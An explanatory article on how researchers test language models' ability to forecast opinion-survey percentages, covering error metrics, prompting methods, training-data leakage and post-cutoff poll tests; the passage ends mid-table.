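# Can language models forecast public opinion surveys before the results are published?

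## What it means to forecast a survey, and how a forecast is scored

An opinion survey puts the same questions to a sample of people and reports the percentage who chose each answer. Forecasting a survey means predicting those percentages without having seen them. Pollsters and political scientists have long done this using experience and earlier polls. Since about 2023, researchers have also tried it with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from huge collections of text to predict how a text continues.

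Forecasting surveys with language models is appealing partly because polls are getting more expensive and a growing share of people don't answer them, as Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) note in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. Forecasts are also one way to find out how much a model has absorbed from its training text, which contains a great deal about what people believe. The same text also contains old poll results, so a correct forecast may come from what the model has learned about society or from a memorized number. Researchers in this field put much of their care into telling the two apart.

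### What a pollster publishes

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 198* (2026) is a typical survey. Pew, a US research organisation, questioned 5,166 American adults between 24 and 30 August 2026. It asked those born before 2001 whether they remember exactly where they were when they heard about the attacks of September 11, 2001. Of those, 83% said yes, 16% said no, and fewer than 1% gave no answer. These three figures are the overall result, the percentage of the whole surveyed population choosing each answer. Pollsters also call this the marginal or the topline.

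A subgroup result gives the percentages for one group of respondents. The polling firm Verasight asked 807 people in its *2026 Client Omnibus Survey* (2026) whether they would consider owning cryptocurrency. The share who said yes was 31% among those aged 18 to 29 and 14% among those 65 and over. Pollsters call a table of such figures a crosstab and each group's column a split.

None of these percentages exactly matches the population's. A different sample of 5,166 adults would have produced slightly different ones. The difference that arises by chance between a poll's result and the population's true figure is called sampling error. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a margin of error of plus or minus 1.6 percentage points for the full sample, at the 95% confidence level, and 7.5 points for the 252 respondents born in 2001 or later. The margin shrinks with the square root of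 the number of respondents, so halving it takes four times as many interviews. A pure random sample of 5,166 would have a margin of about 1.4 points. Pew's is wider because Pew weights its data, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the country on age, education, party and other traits, and unequal weights reduce precision.

The margin of error doesn't cover every source of error. Pew also mentions question wording and the practical difficulties of running a survey. Its cumulative response rate, which accounts for everyone who refused to join the panel or later dropped out, is 3%. To predict the published figure, a forecaster has to predict any resulting distortions as well as public opinion.

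Survey results are also published some time after fieldwork, the period of interviewing. Pew released the September 11 question within weeks but, according to the same document, is holding other questions from the survey for future release. Academic surveys are slower. The General Social Survey is a long-running study of American attitudes by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025), interviews for the 2024 edition ran from April to December of that year. NORC announced the data on 22 May 2025 and later added questions on household pets, credit history and social networks. Some people's answers therefore remained unpublished for more than a year.

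### When a result counts as unseen

That delay matters because a model's training data ends at a fixed date, called the training cutoff. A survey result can relate to that date in three ways.

The cleanest test uses surveys whose fieldwork began after the models' training cutoff. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models this way, using 250 questions from polls conducted between 1 October and 6 November 2026, after all the models had been trained. The training data could not contain the results because nobody had yet answered the questions.

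The cutoff differs from model to model, so the same poll can be new to one and old to another. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for event forecasting, therefore excludes a question only for the models that may already know the answer. Developers' stated cutoffs are also imprecise. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Goel and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November. It then gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November 2023, though they concede that this may have been a lucky guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. *OracleProto* (2026) cites evidence that the effective cutoff varies by source and topic even within one model. Paleka and colleagues suggest adding a buffer of a few months or using the model's release date, which is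 a strict upper bound as long as the model's instructions don't contain newer facts.

A pollster may also have collected the answers but not released the results. This is true of the questions Pew is holding back, and was true of NORC's questions about pets. A model trained during the wait can't have learned the result unless the pollster leaked it, but its training data may cover the weeks when people answered, and perhaps include other published results from the same survey. Forecasting such a result seems easier than forecasting a poll that hasn't happened, because the model doesn't have to predict how opinion will change.

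The least clear case is a result that was public before the model's cutoff but may not have been in its training data. A test on such results is a backtest. Gong and colleagues ran one with GPT-4o mini, whose cutoff is October 2023, on a large American election survey released in March 2023. They thought it unlikely that the training data included the survey's figures for small demographic groups, but acknowledged that they couldn't rule it out. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) spans more than one category, because its survey became public in February 2024, after GPT-4o mini's cutoff but before those of the three other models it compared. The researchers checked for signs of memorisation, reasoning that a model which had memorised the table would reproduce each country's figure almost exactly.

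Such a check catches word-for-word recall but is less good at catching vaguer exposure. Zhang and Stadie (2026) argue in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that vaguer exposure is the normal case. Leakage is any route by which the true result reaches the model before it makes its forecast. The question itself need not appear in the training data, because later articles that take the outcome for granted convey the result just as well.

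Telling a model to disregard whatever it learned after a certain date doesn't prevent leakage. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this instruction on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on them, although the two models scored about the same on questions that neither could have seen. Comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff and attributing any drop to leakage doesn't work either. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, and four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier ones. They attribute this to staleness, because a model has denser information about the months just before its cutoff, and that information ages. Both studies concern events, not polls, but information about opinion ages too, so the problem probably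 carries over.

### Getting percentages out of a model

There are three main ways to obtain percentages. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, give sample prompts that make the differences easy to see. Their example question asks how people would describe their household's financial situation. Suppose that the options run from A, living comfortably, to D, not having enough for basic needs. (The replies in the table are invented.)

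| Method | What the model receives | A possible reply | The step to percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | The question, the four options and the name of a population, with a request for whole percentages that add up to 100 | A 30, B 35, C 25, D 10 | None |
| Simulated respondents | The question, with an instruction to answer as one survey participant, for example a Democrat | "We manage, but there isn't much left over." | Repeat 100 times, assign each reply to an option, count |
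| Token probabilities | The question and the four options, with a request for a single letter | A probability for each letter | Rescale the four probabilities to add up to 100 |

A direct estimate asks the model, as an informed outsider, to estimate how a population's answers are distributed. It takes one query, and the prompt can name any population, such as all adults, Protestants or upper-income households. The wording depends on the kind of model. A post-trained model, which has had further training to act as an assistant, will follow an instruction to give the estimate. A base model, which is trained only to continue text, needs the start of a document that introduces an estimated distribution and stops just before the first number.

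To simulate respondents, researchers have the model answer as one person at a time and count the answers to get percentages, rather than asking it about a whole population. For a base model, Grief-Albert and colleagues wrote the opening of an interview transcript and let the model supply the participant's reply. To simulate a Democrat, they included an earlier exchange in which the participant identifies as one. A second model then matched the free-text replies to answer options, which worked for roughly 80 to 87% of them, depending on the base model. Other researchers describe each person in more detail. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, gave their models six facts about each of 340 real respondents and compared every simulated answer with that person's real one.

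Simulation adds its own sampling error. If a model's answers split 60/40 over many queries, a batch of twenty would typically miss that split by about 11 points, and a batch of 100 by about 5. Simulation also takes more queries. Gong and colleagues drew twenty simulated answers for each question and group, which took 33,600 queries, compared with 1,680 for one round of direct estimates. A shortcut is to have the model write a string of answers in a single reply. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, requested thirty answer letters at a time.

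Using token probabilities avoids the repetition. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each position it computes a probability for every possible token. If the prompt calls for a single letter, the forecaster can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. But these probabilities also reflect things unrelated to opinion, such as a tendency to favour whichever option comes first. Bang and colleagues used this method for their three smallest models. They averaged the probabilities over two orders of the options, then rescaled the result because the raw probabilities were too concentrated on one answer.

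More fundamentally, the probability a model gives to one answer is not the same quantity as a share of people. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, make this point about Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every option. They argue that only a comparison with real surveys can show whether the two agree. Meister and colleagues told models that a coin was biased, gave the exact chance of heads, and asked for a simulated flip. The token probability of heads did not match the chance in the prompt, although the models could state that chance correctly in words and produce strings of thirty flips with about the right share of heads. In tests on published surveys, direct estimates from post-trained models have mostly been more accurate than either token probabilities or simulated answers.

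### Measuring the distance between forecast and result

The simplest score is the mean absolute error, which is the average gap, in percentage points, between the forecast and actual shares. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, a forecast of 52% yes and 48% no misses each share by 8 points, so its mean absolute error is 8 points.

Total variation distance adds up the gaps and halves the sum:

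TV = ½ × Σ |forecast share − actual share|

For the same forecast, the total variation distance is ½ × (0.08 + 0.08) = 0.08. This is the smallest share of the forecast that would have to move to other options to match the result, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. It equals the mean absolute error when a question has two options, but with more options the mean absolute error is smaller, because it divides the same total by the number of options instead of by two. A total variation distance of 0.10 corresponds to a mean absolute error of 10 points on a yes/no question, 5 points with four options and 4 points with five. An average error in points therefore tends to look better on questions with many options.

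Neither score accounts for the order of the answer options. Suppose the true shares on a four-step scale from "very satisfied" to "very dissatisfied" are 20/40/30/10. One forecast, 20/30/40/10, puts ten points one step too low, while another, 10/40/30/20, moves ten points from the top of the scale to the bottom. Both have a total variation distance of 0.10, though the second is clearly worse. Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, also counts how many steps the misplaced share is from where it belongs. It is the sum of the absolute differences between the forecast's and the survey's running totals after each option except the last. The two forecasts score 0.10 and 0.30.

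The Wasserstein distance can detect errors that a comparison of averages misses. In Huang and Lee's data, the average answer from the model Gemini 3 Flash to a five-step question about whether vaccines are safe was only 0.05 steps away from the real average. Yet the Wasserstein distance was 0.38, because the model put 63% of people into one category and almost nobody into the neutral one, which 26% had chosen. Some researchers, including Gong and colleagues, normalise the distance, so figures from different papers aren't always on the same scale.

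### Worth in respondents

A pollster can't tell from a distance of 0.08 whether a forecast is useful. Bang and colleagues convert the error into worth in respondents, the number of randomly chosen people a poll would need to survey to be as accurate, on average, as the forecast.

The conversion needs two quantities. V is the variance of one person's answer, which is θ × (1 − θ) summed over the options, where θ is an option's true share. If a pollster draws n people at random, the squared errors of the poll's shares will on average add up to V/n. G is the forecast's own squared error, summed over the options in the same way. Setting G equal to V/r and solving for r gives the worth:

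r = V / G

In the earlier example, the truth is 60/40 and the forecast is 52/48. V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The forecast misses each option by 0.08, so G is 0.0064 + 0.0064 = 0.0128. The forecast is therefore worth 0.48 / 0.0128 = 37.5 respondents, meaning that a poll of 37 or 38 randomly chosen people would typically miss by 8 points too.

Because the error is squared, halving the miss to 4 points quadruples the forecast's worth, to 150. Zhang and Stadie model a leak as a pull towards the truth from the forecast the model would have made without it, so a pull that goes only halfway removes three quarters of the squared error. If the true result is 60/40, a model that would have forecast 52/48 without the leak, but whose training text nudged it to 56/44, would look four times as good as it is without remembering any figure.

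Lopsided questions are harder to score well on, because even a tiny poll tends to come close. If the true split is 90/10, the same 8-point miss is equivalent to a poll of only 14 respondents. The score also doesn't depend on whether the forecast gets the majority right. If the true split is 51/49, a forecast of 49/51 gets the majority wrong but is still equivalent to a poll of about 625.

Worth is properly an average over many questions, and G and V in the formula are averages too. The result for a single question is mostly luck. Wu and Xiao report six cases in which Jev estimated a share for a whole surveyed population. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for each case separately.

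| Share being forecast | Survey | Jev | Error (points) | Worth, taken alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a retirement account | 56.4% | 69.7% | 13.3 | 14 |
| Has medical debt | 30.0% | 32.0% | 2.0 | 525 |
| View of public education in 2050 | 44.7% | 28.7% | 16.0 | 10 |
| View of political division in 2050 | 70.0% | 76.7% | 6.7 | 47 |
| Men and women are similar as parents | 33.5% | 57.0% | 23.5 | 4 |
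| Men and women are similar at work | 63.3% | 61.3% | 1.9 | about 640 |

The mean absolute error is 10.6 points. Averaging V and G first, as the definition requires, gives a worth of 13 respondents. Averaging the last column instead would give about 207, nearly all of it from two questions where the forecast was very close. The difference shows why the order of operations matters, but six hand-picked questions are far too few to rate a model on.

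Bang and colleagues chose this unit partly because it can be added to the number of real respondents. If a pollster averages the result from n real respondents with the forecast, counting the forecast as r extra people, the combination is as accurate as a survey of n + r respondents. For example, 100 interviews combined with a forecast worth 37.5 are as accurate as 137.5 interviews. This holds on average across questions like those used to estimate r, not for any particular question.

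When a forecast is scored against a small poll, the score must be corrected for the poll's own sampling error. Even a perfect forecast would differ by sampling error from the answers of Pew's 252 youngest respondents, so it would appear only as accurate as a poll of 252 people, or fewer after weighting. Bang and colleagues subtracted the expected sampling error from G where sample sizes were available, which was in their weekly polls and subgroups.

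### Baselines

All of these scores depend heavily on the choice of questions. Giving every option an equal share produces a total variation distance of 0.27 on the 59 economic questions that Grief-Albert and colleagues used, and 0.36 on the mix of questions in Meister and colleagues. A model that scored 0.30 would lose to this empty guess in the one study and beat it in the other. A score therefore means little without a baseline, a cheap forecast that the model must beat on the same questions. Bang and colleagues put several of them on the respondent scale:

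| Baseline | What it requires | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | The number of options | 4 |
| Average result of other questions with the same options | Other published polls | 8 |
| The same question in another country or population | One poll from elsewhere | 10 |
| The overall result, used as the forecast for every group | The poll's own topline | 15 |
| The last wave of the same poll | An earlier result | 286 |

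The first three figures come from 961 older questions, and the last two from American weekly polls in autumn 2026. The unit for the overall result is members of the group in question.

The last wave is by far the most accurate baseline, at least when it is recent; in those weekly polls the median gap was 12 days. A much older wave can also be accurate. When Pew asked its September 11 question in August 2021, 84% said yes, so anyone who copied that figure five years later would have missed by one point. A model that forecast 83% for 2026 would therefore deserve little credit. Even this baseline fails, though, when the pollster changes methods. Pew's telephone survey of August 2016 had found 91%, with slightly different wording. We can't tell from the toplines alone how much of the seven-point fall to 2021 was due to forgetting and how much to the move from telephone to web.

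## Tests on surveys that were already published

Most of what researchers know about how to ask a language model for a forecast comes from backtests, because they can score a forecast of an old survey the same day. Backtests work well for comparing two ways of asking the same model, but they are much less useful for showing how the model would do on a poll that nobody has taken yet, because its training data may include the old survey's result.

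### Direct estimates compared with simulated answers

Later studies build on a comparison by Meister and colleagues. They took 200 questions about politics and values from American and international surveys, and added their own survey, in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various recent books. They then asked five models to produce the answers of a named group, such as Republicans. The table gives the average total variation distance for each way of asking.

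| Model | Direct estimate | Thirty answers in one reply | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic's Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The raw token probabilities were less accurate than giving every option an equal share, which had a distance of 0.363, largely because they were concentrated on one option. Spreading out GPT-4's probabilities with a standard correction called temperature scaling reduced its distance from 0.550 to 0.273, about the same as for its written-out answers. The same correction reduced Llama 3's distance only from 0.495 to 0.469.

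Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Asking for thirty answers instead of percentages raised the error by 9% for GPT-3.5 and by 44% for Opus. Some of this increase comes from using only thirty answers, since even thirty people drawn at random from the true distribution would have an error of 0.115. If that error combines with the model's own as independent errors usually do, it would account for nearly all of GPT-3.5's gap, about half of GPT-4's, and less than a third of Opus's.

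Gong and colleagues compared two ways of using GPT-4o mini to estimate results from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. They picked 84 policy questions, leaving out questions of fact and personal experience, and sorted respondents into 20 groups by ideology (five levels), gender (two) and race (two), which gave 1,680 combinations of question and group. For each combination, the model either estimated the group's percentages once or answered the question twenty times as a randomly chosen member of the group, with a one-sentence justification each time.

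The direct estimate was closer to the survey result than the simulated answers were in 1,299 of the 1,680 cases (77.3%). The average error, measured by normalised Wasserstein distance, was 0.090 for direct estimates and about 0.107 higher, or roughly double, for simulated answers.

Simulation did worse mainly because the simulated people agreed with each other far too much. Suppose 70% of a group supports a policy. A model that plays one member at a time will tend to pick the most likely answer for each, so all twenty simulated members support the policy and the forecast is 100%. GPT-4o mini gave twenty identical answers in many cases. The standard deviation of its simulated answers, a measure of their spread, was on average 0.423 below that of the real ones. For direct estimates, the standard deviation was 0.042 too high. Simulation did better in some cases where the real group was close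 to unanimous, because the real answers also had little spread.

Gong and colleagues tried four versions of the direct request, and the wording mattered very little. Asking for a short justification first reduced the average distance by only 0.003, and a reminder that the distribution need not be symmetrical had no significant effect.

### Predicting where a forecast will be wrong

An average error is of limited use to a pollster with one particular question, so Gong and colleagues tried to predict the size of the error in each case, using only what someone knows before asking the model. They fitted a regression to some of the questions and tested it on others. Its inputs were the group's ideology, gender and race, the number of answer options, the version of the prompt, and an embedding of the question (a list of 100 numbers that represents its meaning).

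On the test questions, this regression had an R² of 0.526, meaning that it accounted for about 53% of the variation in error from case to case. For simulated answers, every regression tried had an R² below 0 on the test questions, which is worse than predicting the average error every time.

Much of the predictive power came from specific combinations of group and topic. A simpler regression that treated group and topic as separate influences had an R² of only 0.312. A pollster could use the language model's estimate where the predicted error is small and spend the interviewing budget where it is large.

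The 53% is best treated as a rough figure, because the regression had 600 terms for combinations of group and topic but only 84 questions to learn from. It also did better on the test questions than on the ones used to fit it (0.526 against 0.474), which is unusual and suggests that the test set was small or fairly easy. The regression predicts the size of a forecast's error but not its direction, except for the error in spread, which it predicted best (R² 0.687). Because that error has a sign, a pollster could in principle correct for it. The pollster would need the same model's forecasts for old questions with known results, and would have to repeat the work for each new model.

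### Which models to ask, and for what

GPT-4o mini is a post-trained model, and its tendency to give the same answer twenty times may not be true of language models in general. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested this with three pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a base model and its post-trained version, and both did both tasks. The questions were 59 economic ones from a Pew survey of 2019, each asked about all adults and about six groups. These are the average total variation distances:

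| Pair | Direct estimate, base | Direct estimate, post-trained | Simulated, base | Simulated, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

Base models were much better at simulating than post-trained models in all three pairs. Post-trained models gave better direct estimates in the two larger pairs. In the smallest pair, the two versions' direct estimates hardly differed, and both were worse than assigning equal shares to every option, which scored 0.271. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers included as an example of a leading model, scored 0.142 with direct estimates, an average error of about 7 points on four-option questions.

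The base models simulated the surveys better than the post-trained models did, but by total variation distance they beat equal shares in only 11 of 21 comparisons. By Wasserstein distance they did so in 20, because the share they misplaced tended to land on a neighbouring option. Some of the error in the simulated columns also comes from the second model, which sorted free-text replies into options. Its agreement with a human expert was good but not close to perfect (a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This can't explain the gap between base and post-trained models, since replies from both were sorted the same way. The post-trained models repeated themselves. Measured by shared word pairs, their replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to each other as the base models' replies were, even though the researchers had turned up the setting that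 makes output more random.

For someone who only wants the percentages, the best option in this test was a direct estimate from a large post-trained model. We don't know whether the base version of a leading model would do better by simulation than its post-trained version does by direct estimate, because the companies don't release those base models.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, covered far more ground, with 45 models and 20 datasets. About a quarter of the datasets are large opinion surveys such as Afrobarometer. The rest include moral dilemmas, choices between gambles and ratings of jokes. In spite of the benchmark's name, the post-trained models give direct estimates: the prompt describes a group, tells the model that it is that group, and requests the percentage who would choose each option. The score is the share of the distance between an equal-shares guess and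 the truth that the model's forecast removes:

S = 100 × (1 − TV of the forecast / TV of equal shares)

A perfect forecast scores 100, and a forecast that gives every answer the same share scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten of the 45 models scored below 0. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't show what current models can do. The comparisons between ways of asking for a forecast will probably stay valid for longer. Hu and colleagues found that every post-trained model they checked scored higher when it stated percentages than when the forecast was taken from its token probabilities, which often scored far below 0.

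They also found that letting a model reason at length before answering made almost no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 40.8 to 39.5 with a reasoning budget, and OpenAI's o4-mini went from 27.8 to 29.0 at a higher effort setting. This fits with the tiny effect of justifications on GPT-4o mini. Using a larger model helped much more, and across eight models the score had a correlation of 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. That is what one would expect if a forecast depends mostly on what the model already knows.

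One result from Hu and colleagues seems to contradict the advice to use post-trained models. They compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree, but lowered them on questions that divide people most evenly. The effect switched from positive to negative at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, on a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (an even split). On a yes/no question, this is a split of about 76 to 24, and many political questions are closer than that.

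But this comparison took the base models' forecasts from token probabilities and the post-trained models' forecasts from stated percentages, so it can't separate the effect of post-training from the effect of the method. A base model with only vague probabilities will also look accurate on an evenly split question, because vague probabilities are close to even. Grief-Albert and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same tasks, so their results are a better guide, although they tested only three pairs of models.

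*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to newer models, and beyond opinion polls to moves in economic games and answers to a personality questionnaire. When Claude Opus 5 answered the personality questions as one described person at a time, the combined answers had a Wasserstein distance of 0.73 from the real ones. When it estimated the distribution directly, the distance was 0.36. The same change reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's distance from 0.88 to 0.39. Resampling the human answers gives 0.26, which is roughly the best score possible. Across all the tasks, simulated answers from the leading general-purpose models had only 53% to 70% of the human spread, so the problem that Gong and colleagues saw in GPT-4o mini has persisted through several generations of models.

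Models that did well with one method tended to do well with the other, though the rank correlation was only 0.51. The clearest exception was Centaur, a Llama model further trained on data from psychology experiments. On the same personality questions, it scored 0.43 when simulating people and 0.78 when estimating directly.

Simulation also did better on one task, in which the models saw a person's answers to 49 of the 50 personality questions and had to predict the last. Twelve of the thirteen general-purpose models came closer to the true distribution by simulating than by estimating it directly. So simulated respondents can be accurate when each is based on a great deal of information about a real person. A pollster with that information has already done most of a survey, but simulation could help fill in a question that was left out.

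Accuracy also depends on what the prompt says about the population. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) asked eight models for direct estimates on questions from the World Values Survey and scored them from 0 to 1, with 1 a perfect match. For China, the average score was 0.812 when the prompt named no country and 0.836 when it did. Adding five real results from China raised it to 0.860, so a forecaster who has earlier results from the same population should include them. Writing the whole prompt in Chinese raised the score to 0.877, and using the language of the questionnaire helped in more than 82% of the 240 combinations of model, country and prompt tested.

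### Why a backtest cannot prove forecasting skill

All these scores would mean more if the models had certainly not seen the answers. Gong and colleagues' survey was public before GPT-4o mini's cutoff, and the Pew survey that Grief-Albert and colleagues used was years older than the models. Hu and colleagues give four reasons for thinking that memorised results matter little in their benchmark:

- Archives hold most of the data in specialised file formats that web scrapers can't read as text.
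- Even a model that had read thousands of individual answers would still need to add them up for a group such as women in Slovakia.
- Scores rise steadily with model size across very different datasets.
- On the Pew questions, which are the likeliest to be in training data, the best models score only about 60, when a model that had memorised the results should be close to 100.

These arguments make it unlikely that models are reproducing whole tables from memory, but they are weaker against partial memory. Pollsters publish final percentages as well as raw data, and newspapers reprint those percentages. A score of 60 is also compatible with a large leak, since partly remembered results that moved a forecast halfway to the truth would raise its score from 20 to 60.

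Meister and colleagues collected the book ratings themselves, so the results could not have been in the models' training data. The models did worse on books than on political and cultural questions. Leakage could explain this difference, but so could the internet containing more about how Republicans and Democrats differ on guns than about how they differ on novels.

Memory could also distort the comparison between methods. A remembered table consists of percentages, so it should help a model that estimates percentages directly more than one that plays a single voter. But memory is unlikely to explain the whole advantage of direct estimates, because the main fault of the simulated answers is that they vary too little, and they would do so whether or not the model had seen the survey.

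The only reliable way to avoid memorised results is to use surveys newer than the model. A model that can search the web may also find the answer there, even if its training data doesn't contain it. Forecasters usually try to prevent this by restricting the search to pages from before a certain date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports an audit of such filters on nearly 400 forecasting questions about events. With Google's filter on, 71% of the questions returned at least one page with important information from after the cutoff, and 41% returned a page that gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81% and 55%.

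Forecasts scored much better when the documents leaked the answer. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, on which a perfect forecaster gets 0 and one who always says 50% gets 0.25. The score was 0.24 with clean documents and 0.10 with documents that leaked the answer strongly or directly.

The filters can fail for several reasons. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and they surround old articles with links to new ones. Search engines also sometimes record the wrong date. Paleka and colleagues add that even a correctly dated page can reveal later information, because today's search engine chose it. When they searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to the time before December 2018, pages about the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although few people outside the field had heard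 of it then. Searches for polls could easily have similar problems. For example, a pollster's page on long-term trends may keep its original date while the pollster adds a row for each new wave.

Paleka and colleagues suggest searching only sources with dependable dates, such as Wikipedia and news sites, or keeping an archive of the web as it stood at different times. The audit of search filters also recommends frozen, time-stamped copies. Removing pages that obviously postdate the cutoff is easier but less reliable, because some get through and because a removed page may have had an earlier version with misleading information that a real forecaster would have had to cope with. Dealing with biased ranking would require an older search method, which would probably find worse material.

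A model can also do as well as human forecasters just by repeating forecasts it has read. Paleka and colleagues point out that many test questions come from prediction markets, where people may have been betting and explaining their reasoning for years before the outcome. The researchers propose giving the model the human forecast and measuring how much the model improves on it.

For surveys, the nearest equivalent is to measure how much a model's forecast improves on the previous wave of the same poll. The backtests above mostly compare models with each other or with a baseline that gives every answer an equal share. Those comparisons can't distinguish a model that has learned patterns in public opinion from one that has memorized the previous wave.

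The choice of questions can also reveal information about the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question asked in 2025 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already had an answer in 2025, that answer had to be no. In one published set of test questions, at least 10% were trivial for this kind of reason. Survey percentages are much less exposed to this problem because every survey produces a result, whatever people answer.

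Paleka and colleagues also warn that outcomes from the same period tend to depend on the same few facts, so a forecaster who happens to be right about one of those facts looks good on many questions at once. This applies to Gong and colleagues' 84 questions, which all come from a single autumn in one country. If GPT-4o mini's estimate of how partisan Americans were that year was roughly correct, it would have improved the model's forecasts on dozens of them. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods.

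They think the ideal test is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the result and then wait. For events this can take months or years, so researchers use backtests instead. Survey results arrive sooner, and some have already come out since a model's training cutoff. Gong and colleagues plan to repeat their test on the 2024 edition of the Cooperative Election Study, which was released in April 2025, well after GPT-4o mini's cutoff. If they use the same model, any drop in accuracy would give a rough upper limit on how much the 2022 results had helped it, because some of the drop would come from the model's knowledge being out of date.

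## Direct forecasts of polls taken after training

The main test by Bang and colleagues uses only polls conducted in October and early November 2026, after the models were trained, so the models could not have memorised the results. Its 250 questions come from 25 releases by nine pollsters, including YouGov, Ipsos and Gallup. Of these questions, 149 are American, 37 British, 28 Australian and 16 Canadian, and the other 20 comprise four from each of five countries in continental Europe. For comparison, the researchers also used 961 questions from seven older survey programmes, whose results were public before the models existed.

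The researchers tested eleven GPT and Claude models and five open models, which anyone can download and run on one or two consumer graphics cards. Each prompt described the respondents and asked for the percentage who chose each option in the actual survey, usually for twenty questions at a time. For the three smallest open models, the researchers used token probabilities instead. The models had no search or other tools, so they could not look up the polls, which were already online when most of the runs took place, on 10 and 11 November.

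The evidence that the GPT and Claude models hadn't seen the results comes partly from the models' own answers about their training cutoffs, which can be wrong by months. The GPT models gave dates between June 2024 and August 2025, and the Claude models gave June 2026. A later check makes a leak less likely. Bang and colleagues froze their procedure and ran the eleven models once on two further reports of a weekly American poll, dated 9 to 16 November, when the models were already in use. The models' forecasts were worth 12 to 33 respondents on these reports, compared with 13 to 31 on the five earlier reports of the same poll. If leaked results had raised the earlier scores, the later ones should have been lower. The check isn't perfect, because 73 of the 126 questions had also appeared in the earlier reports.

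### How far off the forecasts were

Depending on which of the sixteen models made it, a forecast was about as accurate as a random poll of 6 to 23 people on the older surveys and 7 to 49 people on the new polls. If people split 60/40 on a question, a random poll of r people has a root-mean-square error of 49/√r percentage points. This measure of the typical miss gives large misses extra weight. The last column of the table uses this formula to convert the results for the new polls into percentage points.

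| Model | Worth, older surveys | Worth, new polls | Typical miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 6.2 | 6.8 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7.5 | 10.6 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.5 | 16.9 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.2 | 21.6 | 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20.3 | 32.2 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.7 | 32.4 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.7 | 34.6 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23.2 | 49.1 | 7 |

A random sample of 1,000 people would miss by about 1.5 points, so even the best of these forecasts is no substitute for an ordinary national poll. It is still much more accurate than simple guesses that need no model. On the new polls, guessing equal shares for every option was as accurate as surveying 5 people. Copying the average result of other questions with the same options was as accurate as surveying 13, and copying another population's answer to the same question was as accurate as surveying 17. The five open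 models matched surveys of between 7 and 11 people, so they may well be less accurate than copying. The comparison is rough because the researchers could compute the two copying baselines for only 101 and 24 of the 250 questions, respectively.

Every model did better on polls it couldn't have seen than on older surveys it might have seen. The baselines also rose, from 4, 8 and 10 on the older surveys, because the new polls are easier. The new polls also come mostly from countries where all the models do well. The ranking of the models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.98).

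Forecast accuracy also varies widely between questions. On the older surveys, the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of Claude Fable 5.2's squared error. If each question's error is converted separately, the median forecast is worth 59 respondents, which corresponds to a miss of about 6 points on a 60/40 question. A quarter of the forecasts are worth less than 22 respondents (a miss of about 10 points) and a quarter more than 179 (about 4 points). The model is therefore usually closer than its average worth of 23 suggests, but occasionally much further off.

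A pollster who wants a margin of error could treat the forecast as a poll of 23 people. Bang and colleagues found that 95% intervals computed this way contained 96% of the published shares. But the intervals are very wide, about plus or minus 20 points on a 60/40 question. The 96% is also an average over all the surveys, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular question.

### Memorised surveys and unfamiliar countries

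The same two models look very different depending on where the questions come from:

| Source of questions | Number of questions | Equal shares | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
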